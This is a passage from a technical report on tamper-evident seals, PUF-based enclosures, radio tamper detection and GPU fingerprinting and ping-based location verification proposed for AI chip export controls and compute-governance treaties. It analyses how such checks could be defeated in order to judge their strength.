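A second reply is that defeating thousands of seals unnoticed is harder than defeating one, mainly because the risk of discovery is greater. The extra work is modest. At the median figures from the Los Alamos tests, one practised person could defeat 2,107 seals in about 25 hours, using less than $200 of additional supplies. But Johnston and Garcia point out that defeat is a matter of probability, because inspectors sometimes miss crude attacks and sometimes catch subtle ones. If the holder has defeated every seal,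 and an inspector examines 300 of them with only a 1% chance of noticing each defeat, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

That calculation assumes that each seal gives the inspector a separate chance. If the attack leaves nothing that the normal inspection can detect, examining 300 seals is no better than examining one. False alarms also matter, because an inspector who wrongly suspects 1% of untouched seals would flag about three of 300 even if the holder had done nothing. One suspicious seal would then prove very little, and the holder could explain it as a false alarm. Inspecting many seals helps the verifier only when a defeated seal is noticeably more likely to arouse suspicion than an untouched one.

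Better procedures are the most direct way to increase that difference. Johnston and colleagues judged that 60% of their attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. These more often involved changing how people fit and inspect the seal than changing its design. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were more difficult or expensive. For adhesive labels, *Choosing Seals and Using PSA Seals* recommends cleaning the surface first and feeling it for any treatment that would weaken the bond. The glue needs more than 48 hours to reach full strength.

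These percentages are the team's expert judgement, not measurements of how many more attacks inspectors caught after changing their procedures. The team also found that users almost never made the changes it recommended. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who are alarmed by a demonstration, relax when they hear of a simple countermeasure, and then never introduce it.

### Seals that erase a secret

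Johnston's team thought conventional seals were fundamentally flawed because an intruder has until the next inspection to repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. An "anti-evidence" seal instead stores a secret and erases it when someone opens the container. The intruder then has no damage to repair, and would have to restore information the seal no longer holds.

Johnston and colleagues describe five electronic prototypes. One of them, the Time Trap, contains a small processor, a display and a light sensor, and works as follows:

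1. When the verifier switches it on, the seal picks a random secret key, and the verifier keeps a copy. The seal then goes inside the container.
2. Every minute, the seal uses the key to calculate a new two-letter code for that time. The display stays blank.
3. When light enters the container, the seal erases the key within microseconds. It then permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute.
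4. The inspector opens the container and checks that the display shows the current time and the correct code for it.

If an intruder has already opened the container, the display will show the wrong time. The intruder could reset the seal or replace it with a counterfeit, but that seal would have to show the right code when it is inspected. Without the key, the intruder has to guess the code. It has two letters, each one of 13, so there are 169 possible codes.

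The other prototypes hide different secrets. The Blinking Lights Seal flashes lights to show a two-digit number, but only if someone enters the right password on the first attempt. The Talking Truck Cargo Seal speaks a slogan from an imaginary trucking company when it receives the right password by radio. If the password is wrong or someone has opened the truck, it speaks a different slogan, so the intruder doesn't learn that the seal has detected anything.

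| Seal | Secret | Chance of guessing it | Cost of parts in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Trap | Two letters | 1 in 169 | $8 |
| Blinking Lights | Two digits, each from 1 to 5 | 1 in 25 | $5 |
| Talking Truck | One of 135 slogans | 1 in 135 | $20, plus $45 for a handheld unit |
| Talking Truck, food version | Three foods from a list of 256 | About 1 in 17 million | No separate figure |

Someone who learns to repair a conventional seal can use the same method on the next one. With anti-evidence seals, an intruder has to guess a new secret each time, so the chance of escaping detection falls with every additional seal. The chance of guessing correctly for two Time Traps is 1 in 28,561, provided that the intruder has triggered the sensors and has no other way to learn the secrets.

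The verifier must therefore keep every secret safe from the day it fits the seal until the inspection. Anyone who obtains the key or the password and the expected answer can program a counterfeit. The seal must also erase its own copy completely. Attestation keys have the same problems, although a stolen seal secret works for only one seal and one period of use.

The seal also depends on its sensors. A light sensor works only if the container is nearly light-tight, and an intruder who gets past the sensors never triggers the erasure. The Time Trap can monitor up to 14 additional sensors, for example to detect movement or changes in a magnetic field. Adding sensors leaves fewer ways in but makes false alarms more likely. After a false alarm, the seal has already erased its secret, so it cannot help show that there was no intrusion.

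Batteries create a similar problem. The Time Trap erases its key if the voltage drops too far, because an attacker might try to disable the seal by draining its battery. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that no electronic seal can reliably tell a failed battery from tampering. A verifier therefore has to decide in advance how to treat a seal that has gone blank.

The developers rated the five prototypes from "medium" to "high" for security, but they called these ratings speculation because none of the designs was finished. They were also rating their own inventions, and Johnston and Garcia had warned that people who test their own products tend to find few weaknesses. By 2010 the team had more than 20 anti-evidence designs. Johnston and Warner accepted that such seals would require more work than most users were doing. In their list of problems, they listed first that nobody was interested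 in better seals.

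## Enclosures whose own structure is the fingerprint

An anti-evidence seal erases its secret only if a sensor detects the opening and a battery still powers the circuit. An enclosure that acts as a PUF can avoid both conditions, at least while the device is switched off. This is because the device derives its key from random variations in the wrapping, and cutting the wrapping changes those variations.

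### Meshes, batteries and key erasure

Banks and payment companies keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which use the keys without releasing them. The US government's standard for such modules, FIPS 140, has four security levels. From level 3 upwards, a module must detect physical attacks and erase its keys (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, *Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021). Amazon's level 3 module has a removable cover with a switch that triggers the erasure. IBM's 4767 card, which reached level 4, has a conductive mesh around it and sensors for voltage and temperature.

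In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe the mesh on an earlier IBM card, the 4765. Thin conductive tracks zigzag across four layers of a flexible plastic envelope, and on the most sensitive layer they are no more than 0.3 millimetres apart. The layout varies from card to card, and an opaque resin covers the envelope. A circuit inside constantly checks the tracks and erases the keys if a track breaks.

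The circuit needs a battery whenever the card has no other power, which causes several problems:

- Transport: the battery has to power the circuit from the factory onwards, and the journey may be hotter, colder or rougher than the data centre. To avoid false alarms, manufacturers typically send the modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs.
- Storage: a spare module uses up its battery on the shelf.
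- Lifetime: the owner has to maintain the battery. If it runs flat, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure that the module is still unopened.

A rival module from HP needs ten batteries. The IBM 4765 is also specified to operate only between 10 and 35 °C.

Staat and colleagues knew of no successful public attack on a state-of-the-art module, although manufacturers publish little about their designs. A designer cannot simply remove the battery, because an attacker could then cut a track while the power is off and bridge the gap with a matching resistor, and the mesh would pass its check at the next start-up.

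### A coating over one chip

In *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*, Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues (2006) turned a chip's protective coating into a PUF. They sprayed the chip with a hard, opaque coating containing particles of two titanium compounds. Sensors in the chip's top metal layer measured the coating's capacitance, which is the charge it holds at a given voltage. Capacitance depends on the particles directly above each sensor, so it varies randomly across the chip. Measuring it from outside gives different values.

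Each test chip had 31 sensors, one of which was a reference to cancel the effects of temperature and supply voltage. The other 30 gave three bits each, for a 90-bit fingerprint. Fingerprints from different chips differed in about half their bits, while repeated readings of one chip differed in fewer than four. An ideal error-correcting code could turn the 90 bits into a key of about 66 bits. The researchers calculated that a 128-bit key would need a 174-bit fingerprint, or 58 sensors.

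To simulate an attack, the team used a focused ion beam to make two pits in the coating, each 0.1 millimetres square and a quarter as deep as the coating. This changed 14 of the 90 bits, more than the four the code was meant to correct. The beam also implants ions in the coating, which affects sensors some distance away.

Some of the information survives the damage. Tuyls and colleagues considered an attacker who makes a hole, reads the altered measurements with a probe and searches for the original key. For a 128-bit key they estimated about 2⁵¹ candidates, although their formula gives closer to 2⁵⁹. Either number is far below 2¹²⁸, and a well-funded attacker might be able to search that many candidates.

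The coating covers only the top of the chip, and Tuyls and colleagues left open whether it could protect the back. In 2013 Helfmeier and others bypassed the tamper detection of other chips by probing them from the back. A coating also doesn't protect the memory modules and wiring outside the chip, where WireTap and TEE.fail collected their data.

### A cover for a whole circuit board

Immler and colleagues applied the idea to a complete circuit board. The batteryless envelope they described in 2018 needed a custom manufacturing process. They later described a cover made from ordinary flexible circuit board, about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It contains 16 transmitting electrodes that cross 16 receiving electrodes, with an electrical shield on either side. Tiny differences in the shape and roughness of the copper make each crossing's capacitance slightly different.

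The device derives its key in five steps:

1. A circuit under the cover checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
2. It sends opposite signals through two neighbouring transmitting electrodes and measures what reaches a receiving electrode that crosses both. The capacitance that the two crossings have in common cancels out, which leaves the random difference between them.
3. It does this for eight pairs of transmitting electrodes and 16 receiving electrodes, which gives 128 values. It assigns each value to one of 40 ranges.
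4. Error correction turns the ranges into an exact key, using helper data from enrolment.
5. The key decrypts the device's software and other secrets.

Each value contributes about 3.5 bits of unpredictability on a cautious measure, or about 440 bits for the whole cover. That total doesn't allow for what the helper data reveals or for some correlation between neighbouring values. The researchers based their statistics on 115 covers.

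The tracks and the gaps between them are each 0.1 millimetres wide. A hole 0.3 millimetres across spans a track, a gap and another track, so it must cut at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. Immler and colleagues chose this hole size because commercial meshes and the payment industry's test requirements imply a similar limit. A 0.2 millimetre hole will still cut at least one electrode, but a 0.1 millimetre hole may miss them all.

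### Drilling and repair

The researchers drilled into several covers and compared the 128 values before and after. They had to switch off the check for broken electrodes, because it alone would have detected every unrepaired hole.

| Attack | Values that no longer matched |
|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode | 127 |
| 0.3 mm hole near the centre | 47 |
| 5 mm hole, electrodes reconnected with fine wire | 18 |
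| 0.3 mm hole, electrodes reconnected | 8 |

Even eight wrong values are more than the three to five that temperature changes typically cause, so a device with any of these holes should fail to derive its key. But repair greatly reduces what the attacker has to guess, from about 62 bits (eighteen values at 3.5 bits each) to about 28 bits (eight values), or fewer than 300 million possibilities. Immler and colleagues accept that neither search is computationally infeasible for an attacker who can obtain the remaining values from inside the device.

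For such cases, the circuit also measures the capacitance of each crossing on its own, and both repaired covers showed changes large enough to raise an alarm. Detecting a well-repaired cover therefore depends partly on the kind of yes-or-no check that the fingerprint was meant to replace. An attacker might be able to disable the alarm, but doing so would not recover a missing part of the key.

The repair tests favoured the attacker in some ways. For the 5-millimetre hole, the researchers exposed the target chip in advance, left out the heatsink and reconnected the inner electrodes before fitting the cover. They could not test a "Frankenstein" attack, in which an attacker patches a hole with a piece of another cover. X-ray images showed the tracks but gave no useful information about the capacitances.

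### Temperature, ageing and servicing

An enclosure has to tolerate harmless changes, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. Between −20 and 60 °C, the values that Immler and colleagues examined drifted by up to 130 units after compensation. They made each range about 500 units wide to absorb the drift, which reduced the information in each value. They expect an attacker to work at the enrolment temperature, so that the error correction can offset the effects of drilling instead of temperature drift.

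To simulate ageing, the team repeatedly dried the covers at 110 °C and exposed them to humid air at 90 °C. Most values returned to within 30 units of their original level. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which the final resin would normally hold in place. The team did not age the measuring circuit, and the temperature test used one circuit board and three covers without resin. The published tests did not include vibration, which a server would experience during transport by lorry and, to some extent, from its own fans.

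Even the legitimate owner cannot open the finished unit for repairs. If ageing shifts the values too far, the owner can enrol the device again, which is reasonable when the owner is protecting their own keys. A verifier who distrusts the holder cannot allow unsupervised re-enrolment, because the holder could open the device, alter it, fit a new cover and enrol the result. This verifier must treat a new enrolment as a new seal and inspect the contents again.

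### Entry while the power is on

Once the device has started, its key is in working memory, and a hole in the cover no longer destroys the key. The circuit must therefore keep measuring the cover and trigger an erasure if the measurements change. One pass over all 128 values takes about 38 milliseconds, or 384 if the circuit averages ten passes to reduce noise. The circuit also sends the rest of the device a "heartbeat" signal, so that an intruder cannot prevent the erasure just by silencing the alarm. The device needs enough stored energy to finish erasing if somebody cuts the power.

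This is ordinary tamper response, with the usual risk of false alarms. The fingerprint replaces the battery only while the device is off. A server in a data centre runs almost continuously, so the fingerprint would protect it mainly during transport, storage and power cuts. The coating PUF has no continuous monitoring. Instead, the chip derives the key only when it needs it and deletes it afterwards, which shortens the time the key is exposed.

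### Radio waves inside a computer case

Wrapping a whole server in fine mesh would be difficult. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside the metal case and measured how radio signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz travelled from one to the other. The signals reflect off the walls and components, so a new object changes the received signal. The system compares each measurement with one taken at enrolment and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

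A robot pushed needles through holes the researchers had already drilled in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. The researchers then tested a running Dell server for ten days, switching its processors between idle and full load about every three hours. The system detected a needle 1 millimetre thick, inserted 40 millimetres, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, the figure fell to between 90 and 108.

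The researchers set the threshold just high enough to accept every reading of the untouched server, so there were no false alarms. They did not test that threshold on a second server or after transporting the first. The 117 positions also leave out most of the places where a needle could enter but antenna coverage was poor. Detection is also less sensitive close to the walls, so an attacker might reach the main circuit board from below. Staat and colleagues suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect, but they did not try one.

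One advantage of the radio system over a glued cover for servers is that the owner can close the case after a repair and record a new reference. But it still needs a battery, because it has to treat a loss of power as a loss of integrity. *Enclosure-PUF*, an earlier talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, proposed using a case's radio behaviour to protect secrets without any circuit to detect attacks or delete data, which would restore the main advantage of the fingerprinted cover. Staat and colleagues caution that this would first require establishing how unpredictable the radio measurements are, which they did not attempt.

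### Fans and simulated cases

Staat and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not calculate how a needle would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who builds or simulates a copy of the case, works out the needle's effect and transmits a signal that cancels it.

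Their defence is a small panel of 64 reflecting elements, each of which the system can switch between two states. Changing the setting changes how signals travel through the case, so an attacker who does not know the setting cannot calculate the right cancelling signal. The researchers tested this by calculation, using signals measured in a desktop computer with and without a needle. An attacker who knew the setting could cancel most of the needle's effect, but one who had to use an average over many settings hid fewer than 10% of the insertions at the most favourable frequencies. The defence works only while the setting stays secret, so the panel's controller needs protection too.

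The panel also helped with the problem of the computer's fan. The table gives results for a needle 0.3 millimetres thick and a narrow band of radio frequencies.

| Panel setting | Fan | Threshold set with | False alarms | Insertions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
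| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the panel almost removed the effect of the fan, but the system still missed about a fifth of the insertions. A false alarm rate of 2.4% would also be far too high for a device that erases its keys. At four readings a second, roughly the speed of the main instrument in the server experiment, that rate would cause a false alarm about every ten seconds. A wider band detects more insertions, and a 7 gigahertz band missed none with the fan off, but transmitting over such a wide range may conflict with radio regulations.

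### A room with mirrors

The radio method can also monitor a room. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, placed radio-wave mirrors in a room and used the reflections to verify remotely that nothing had been disturbed. The room and its contents act as a PUF, with the mirrors' orientations as the challenge and the radio measurements as the response. The verifier enrols many random arrangements of the mirrors and later asks for one of them. If somebody has moved an object since enrolment, the waves scatter differently.

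The researchers intended the method for parties who distrust each other and have secrets to protect, as with stored nuclear warheads. The funders included the US National Nuclear Security Administration, according to CASA's *monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*. One of the researchers, Alexander Glaser, had also worked on the buddy tag, which detects only its own movement. The room's response instead depends on everything that affects the radio waves, including the warheads' containers. The response cannot show what is inside the containers, so the verifier has to establish that before enrolment. The method suits only rooms that nobody needs to enter, because moving a container for maintenance would look the same as removing it.

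The experiment is related to "virtual proofs of reality", an idea that team member Ulrich Rührmair and others proposed in 2015. A virtual proof tries to establish a physical fact at a distance without relying on a secret key in a sensor, because the holder could extract the key and use it to sign false readings. Instead, the verifier sends a challenge that the holder could not foresee, and the physical fact affects the response. The holder can still deceive the verifier by predicting the right response.

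A holder with custody of the room can measure it too, and could try to learn its responses before moving anything. The risk is clearest for the 64-element panel, which Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest using for virtual proofs. If every wave bounced off only one element, the signal at each frequency would be a fixed part plus 64 contributions, each added or subtracted according to the setting. Sixty-five well-chosen measurements would then suffice to calculate the response to all 2⁶⁴ settings. The same weakness made arbiter PUFs easy to model. In a closed metal case, waves bounce many times, so the relationship between the settings and the signal is more complicated. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues leave open whether that makes the responses hard enough to predict.

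## Recognising an AI accelerator by its own behaviour

Tags, seals and fingerprinted enclosures all add something to the object, which is difficult once a processor is in a customer's data centre. It would be easier for a verifier to use differences the processor already has. GPUs of the same model differ slightly in speed and in how their memory starts up, and ordinary software can measure some of these differences. It is much less certain that such a fingerprint would still work if the processor's holder tried to defeat it.

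### Differences between identical graphics chips

In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015), Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen looked for SRAM start-up patterns in ordinary computer parts. They modified the software at every stage of start-up on an AMD CPU, but the CPU had always cleared its registers and cache before they could read them.

An older Nvidia graphics card, the GTX 295, did not clear its memory, so researchers could read its start-up values. Across 17 GPUs, readings of the same GPU differed in about 5% of their bits, and readings of different GPUs differed in 40% to 60%, which made the memory an accidental but usable PUF. A newer driver cleared much of the memory, and the researchers could not read start-up values from a newer Nvidia card. Manufacturers have good reason to clear memory, because leftover data can leak from one program to another. Anyone with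 full control of the computer could also read the pattern and impersonate the GPU.

Differences in speed are harder to remove. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) measured them from a web page. A GPU has many execution units that work in parallel. The page makes the GPU draw several points at once and attaches a long calculation to one of them, so the total time depends mainly on the unit that handles that point. Repeating this with different points gives a profile of the chip.

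Software trained on earlier profiles picked the right PC 95.8% of the time among ten PCs with the same Nvidia GPU, and 63.7% of the time among 23 PCs with the same Intel chip. Swapping the processors of two computers also swapped their profiles.

The profiles were not very stable, however. For one set of ten PCs, accuracy was 93% at best but only 50.3% after the computers restarted. A browser update reduced accuracy from about 90% to 60%. With ten earlier collections from each volunteer's own device, the software identified 9% of new readings, compared with 0.05% by guessing.

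The team also tested another method, in which many threads (parallel strands of a program) compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time. The order in which they get the lock is the fingerprint. This took 150 milliseconds and identified the same ten PCs with 98% accuracy. Laor and Oren, in *LockedApart*, later used a similar method through a newer browser interface. This version was more accurate than the drawing method, and was 16 times faster on six PCs and 310 times faster on four phones.

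### Locating a chip by its response time

Interest in fingerprinting AI chips comes partly from export controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes in *Location Verification for AI Chips* how a verifier could check a chip's location by sending it a ping, a short message that calls for an immediate reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

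maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

In an example based on real network measurements, a server in Osaka pings a chip in Tokyo. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 933 kilometres of Osaka and is very unlikely to be in China. If the chip is in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres away. The verifier then cannot rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

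A holder can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is evidence that something is nearby, while a slow one proves little. Radio links can be faster than fibre. The verifier could allow for this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS estimates that chips whose reported location is true might then fail more than half the time.

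With enough servers, the method can be quite precise. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a test that used 168 measuring points around the world to locate a rented Nvidia B200 to within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The round trip to the nearest point took 0.79 milliseconds, so the GPU could be no more than 79 kilometres from it.

A ping shows only that something nearby has replied, so a holder could leave a decoy in Tokyo to answer pings while the real chip works elsewhere. IAPS proposes that the chip sign its replies, but this works only if the holder cannot extract the signing key and give it to the decoy. Researchers have extracted keys from server processors.

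The problem may soon matter in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would make the US Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips, and would allow pings as one method.

### A race that depends on a seed

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose replacing the key with a fingerprint. Their scheme has four steps:

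1. Before a GPU is sold, the verifier runs a fingerprinting function on it with many different seeds and stores the results. A seed is a number that determines a series of random-looking choices.
2. After the sale, a server sends the GPU a seed that it has not used before.
3. The GPU runs the function with that seed and returns the result.
4. The server compares the result with the stored ones and checks how long the reply took.

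The function makes threads race to update a shared counter. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU used for AI, has 132 multiprocessors, each of which can run many threads. In each round, the seed determines which thread in each multiprocessor takes part and how long it waits. The thread then reads the counter and adds one, so the number it reads shows its place in the order. Small hardware differences affect this order, and the numbers from many rounds form the fingerprint.

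To compare two fingerprints, the verifier adds up the absolute differences between their entries. For example, the distance between (3, 7, 5) and (4, 7, 3) is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The closest stored fingerprint indicates which GPU replied.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs for enrolment and the other two for verification, and averaged the results over the possible splits. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), compared with about 4% for guessing. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

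This is a strong result for unmodified hardware, but the right GPU was always among the 24 candidates. A verifier also has to reject decoys that it never enrolled, so it needs a maximum distance for accepting a match. Setting one may be difficult, because some runs on the same GPU differed widely. Taking the better of two runs makes the verifier more likely to accept a genuine GPU, but also more likely to accept a decoy.

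Tee and Happel call the function a proof of concept. They want tests on more GPUs and seeds, and evidence that the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and changes in temperature. Software updates could also change the fingerprints, since drivers and browsers affected the earlier ones.

### Run time and distance

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious problem for measuring distance. As with the slow security chips that Parno considered, the server can subtract the expected run time but not its variation. If the run time is uncertain by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, so is the round trip, which adds 14.5 milliseconds each way, or 2,900 kilometres. In the Osaka example, the limit for the Tokyo chip would grow from 933 to 3,833 kilometres, far enough to include Shanghai.

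The table compares this with the 150-millisecond race that Laor and colleagues tried.

| Uncertainty in run time | Added distance, 2.9-second run | Added distance, 150-millisecond run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 290 km | 15 km |
| 1% | 2,900 km | 150 km |
| 7% | 20,300 km | 1,050 km |

With 7% uncertainty in the run time, the longer run gives no information about location, because a signal could travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back within that margin. To keep the added distance below 100 kilometres, the verifier must know the run time to within one millisecond, or about 0.03%. Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent run time would hide a move, but they do not report how much theirs varies.

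A shorter race would help most. The 150-millisecond version was about 20 times faster, but the researchers tested it on ten PCs with older Intel graphics, so it may not work as well on an H200.

The verifier needs one reply that is both fast and specific to the chip. If it used a quick ping to measure distance and a separate, slow fingerprint to check identity, the decoy could answer the ping itself and forward the seed to the real chip.

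### Enrolling the seeds

As with the challenges of a strong PUF, the verifier can use each seed only once. Enrolling 1,000 seeds with eight runs each would take

1,000 × 8 × 2.9 seconds = 23,200 seconds,

or about 6.4 hours per GPU. For 10,000 GPUs, that is about 64,000 hours of GPU time before any of them goes on sale. With one check a day, the seeds would last 2.7 years. With one an hour, they would last six weeks. The verifier could then enrol more, but the GPU would be in the holder's custody, so the verifier would need another way to know that it was enrolling the right one.

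The list of seeds has to stay secret. A holder who obtained it could record the GPU's replies to all 1,000 in 48 minutes, then move the GPU and leave the recordings with a decoy. Without the list, the holder would have to record a reply to every possible seed. If the seed is a 32-bit number, that means 4.3 billion runs, which would take one GPU nearly 400 years. The verifier should also use different seeds for each GPU. Otherwise, a holder with several GPUs could see a seed arrive at one and run it on the others in advance.

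In the extended version of *DrawnApart*, dated July 2026, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues make a similar calculation for their drawing method. Choosing up to five operations from a list of ten gives 111,110 possible challenges, which would take about 30 hours to record at one per second. That might deter someone impersonating a stranger's computer, but a holder has the GPU all the time. They note that the verifier could easily add more operations, but they used the same challenge throughout their experiments, so they have not shown that varying it would stop recordings from working.

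### Maps of delays inside the chip

Alpay and Başaran (2026) use a fingerprint that does not depend on a seed. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, they measured how long each multiprocessor takes to fetch data from different parts of a shared cache. The times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on where the multiprocessor and the data were on the chip.

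Two L40s had average times that differed by only 0.28 cycles, but their patterns of fast and slow multiprocessors were different enough for a classifier to tell the two GPUs apart every time. Each multiprocessor's average time hardly changed during an hour at full load, but the finer details did change. A classifier trained on an idle chip to recognise individual multiprocessors was right only 8.5% of the time when the chip was busy.

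Comparing two GPUs can show that chips of the same model differ, but not how often two would look alike. Alpay and Başaran suspect that some of the difference comes from which two of the design's 144 multiprocessors are switched off. There are only 10,296 ways to choose two, so this alone could not distinguish every GPU in a large fleet.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines a similar map with ping-based location. It argues that this prevents relay, because a decoy near the server cannot reproduce the enrolled chip's map. But the decoy can answer the pings itself and return a map recorded on the real chip. The combination is more useful to a customer who wants to notice when an otherwise honest cloud provider has switched GPUs.

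### How a holder could defeat the race

A holder who wants to move an enrolled GPU and leave a decoy in its place has three main options.

One way to hide the GPU's true location is to speed up the function. Tee and Happel warn that the holder might do this by optimising the code or overclocking the GPU (running it above its normal speed). Finishing 1% early would allow the holder to move the GPU up to 2,900 kilometres further away without increasing the total response time.

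The run time of ordinary calculations is easier to predict. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) use timed tasks to check whether a GPU is doing the work it claims. One task is multiplying large matrices. GPUs do this at a very consistent speed, and it is hard to pass the work to slower hardware and still finish in time. But any GPU of the same model would return the same answer, and Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

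A holder could also model the GPU and run the model on the decoy. With access to the GPU, they could collect about 30,000 replies a day, each containing many numbers. By comparison, a few thousand one-bit replies are enough to model an arbiter PUF. The model of the GPU would have to finish within the time limit, but its output would only need to be as close to the stored fingerprint as a rerun on the real GPU would be.

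In an extra test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, Tee and Happel confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints. This does not show that the fingerprints are hard to predict, because the seed determines which threads race and how long they wait, so it would change the result on any GPU. If each chip's own contribution stayed much the same from seed to seed, a holder could measure it once and add it to the output of another H200.

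The third option is relay, where the fingerprint is correct and only the timing can reveal the deception.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many different functions, including some that the holder has never seen. The verifier would still have to enrol every GPU with each secret function before selling the GPU, which would take several more hours per function with 1,000 seeds each.

### Tests that would establish resistance

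Tee and Happel developed their function by trial and error, because the inner workings of GPUs are proprietary. Without a theory of why the race differs between chips, confidence has to come from experiments, and the important ones are:

- Scale: enrol thousands of GPUs of one model, then measure how often the verifier rejects a genuine one and how often it accepts one that was never enrolled.
- Stability: repeat the readings over months, after restarts, transport and driver updates, and at different temperatures and workloads.
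- Run time: measure the normal variation, then let specialists who control the GPU's software, clock speed and cooling try to finish early.
- Modelling: give specialists the function, the GPU and unlimited time with it, then ask them to answer new seeds on a different GPU within the time limit.
- Relay: move GPUs known distances away and find out how far they can go before the verifier notices.

Manufacturers could make these tests more informative by sharing what they know about the chip's design. Even so, if specialists fail to model the race, they show only that it resisted the methods they tried.

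An on-site inspector could avoid the distance problem by disconnecting the server from every network before running the function. A 2.9-second run would then be acceptable, and the fingerprint could help identify a GPU without relying on its key. The inspector would still need evidence that the holder had not put a model of the GPU on another chip.

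## Tagging, sealing and enclosing AI accelerators

Tee and Happel fingerprint GPUs using a race between threads, but their method has not yet been tested against a holder who tries to imitate it. Other proposals would give AI accelerators (GPUs and similar processors) physical protection instead. Some aim to catch smugglers who divert exported chips to forbidden countries. Others are for a possible treaty on AI, under which rival states would check what happens in each other's data centres. A measure that works against smugglers, who want to make a profit, may fail against a state, which might spend billions on cheating.

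### A processor that monitors the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the most detailed of these designs, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Its guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the amount of computation in one training run. Its secure enclosure stops the owner from altering the processor or feeding it false data. The processor can then sign a certificate that the owner has kept to the rules, without revealing the AI model or its training data.

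Like any attestation, the certificate is worthless if the owner can open the enclosure unnoticed and extract the key.

### From one chip to a whole building

The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to an entire data centre. The choice determines what an intruder can reach without opening the enclosure.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Manufacturers can add it early, and tampering takes specialised laboratory equipment | Data leaving the chip needs encryption |
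| Accelerator board | It also covers the wiring around the chip | Each new board may need a new enclosure |
| Server | It keeps intruders away from the memory modules | Power, data and cooling all have to cross the boundary |
| Rack | One standard design can suit several kinds of accelerator | One opening exposes many accelerators |
| Building | It can use existing guards, fences and cameras | Staff and equipment go in and out all the time |

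The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks placed interposers between the processor and its memory. An enclosure around the whole server would have kept the interposers out, but one around only the chip would not have. Petrie and Aarne suggest using more than one enclosure, because an outer one makes it harder to get tools to the inner one.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, proposes pairing the components on a board, so that each would check the identity of its neighbours and would not work in a new combination. This would make it harder to strip accelerators for parts, which the paper considers a real risk because of 2023 reports of assembly lines converting gaming cards for AI data centres. But pairing would also complicate legitimate repairs.

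### Heat, repairs and existing hardware

An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure around eight of them has to let out up to 9.6 kilowatts while keeping probes out. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one can contain the cooler, but the heat still has to get through the enclosure's wall.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through metal-coated foam with no straight path through it. A radio sensor would detect any change in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall, so no pipe would lead from outside to the chip. These are design suggestions, and O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers have not extensively tested existing protections on the powerful chips used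 for AI training.

Repairs are a problem because the enclosure should stay closed for security. Suppose one accelerator in 20 fails each year. The chance of at least one failure within a year is about 34% in an enclosure with eight accelerators and 97.5% in one with 72, the number in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. The owner could include spares and leave failed accelerators in place. After three years, about ten of the 72 accelerators (14%) in the larger enclosure would have failed.

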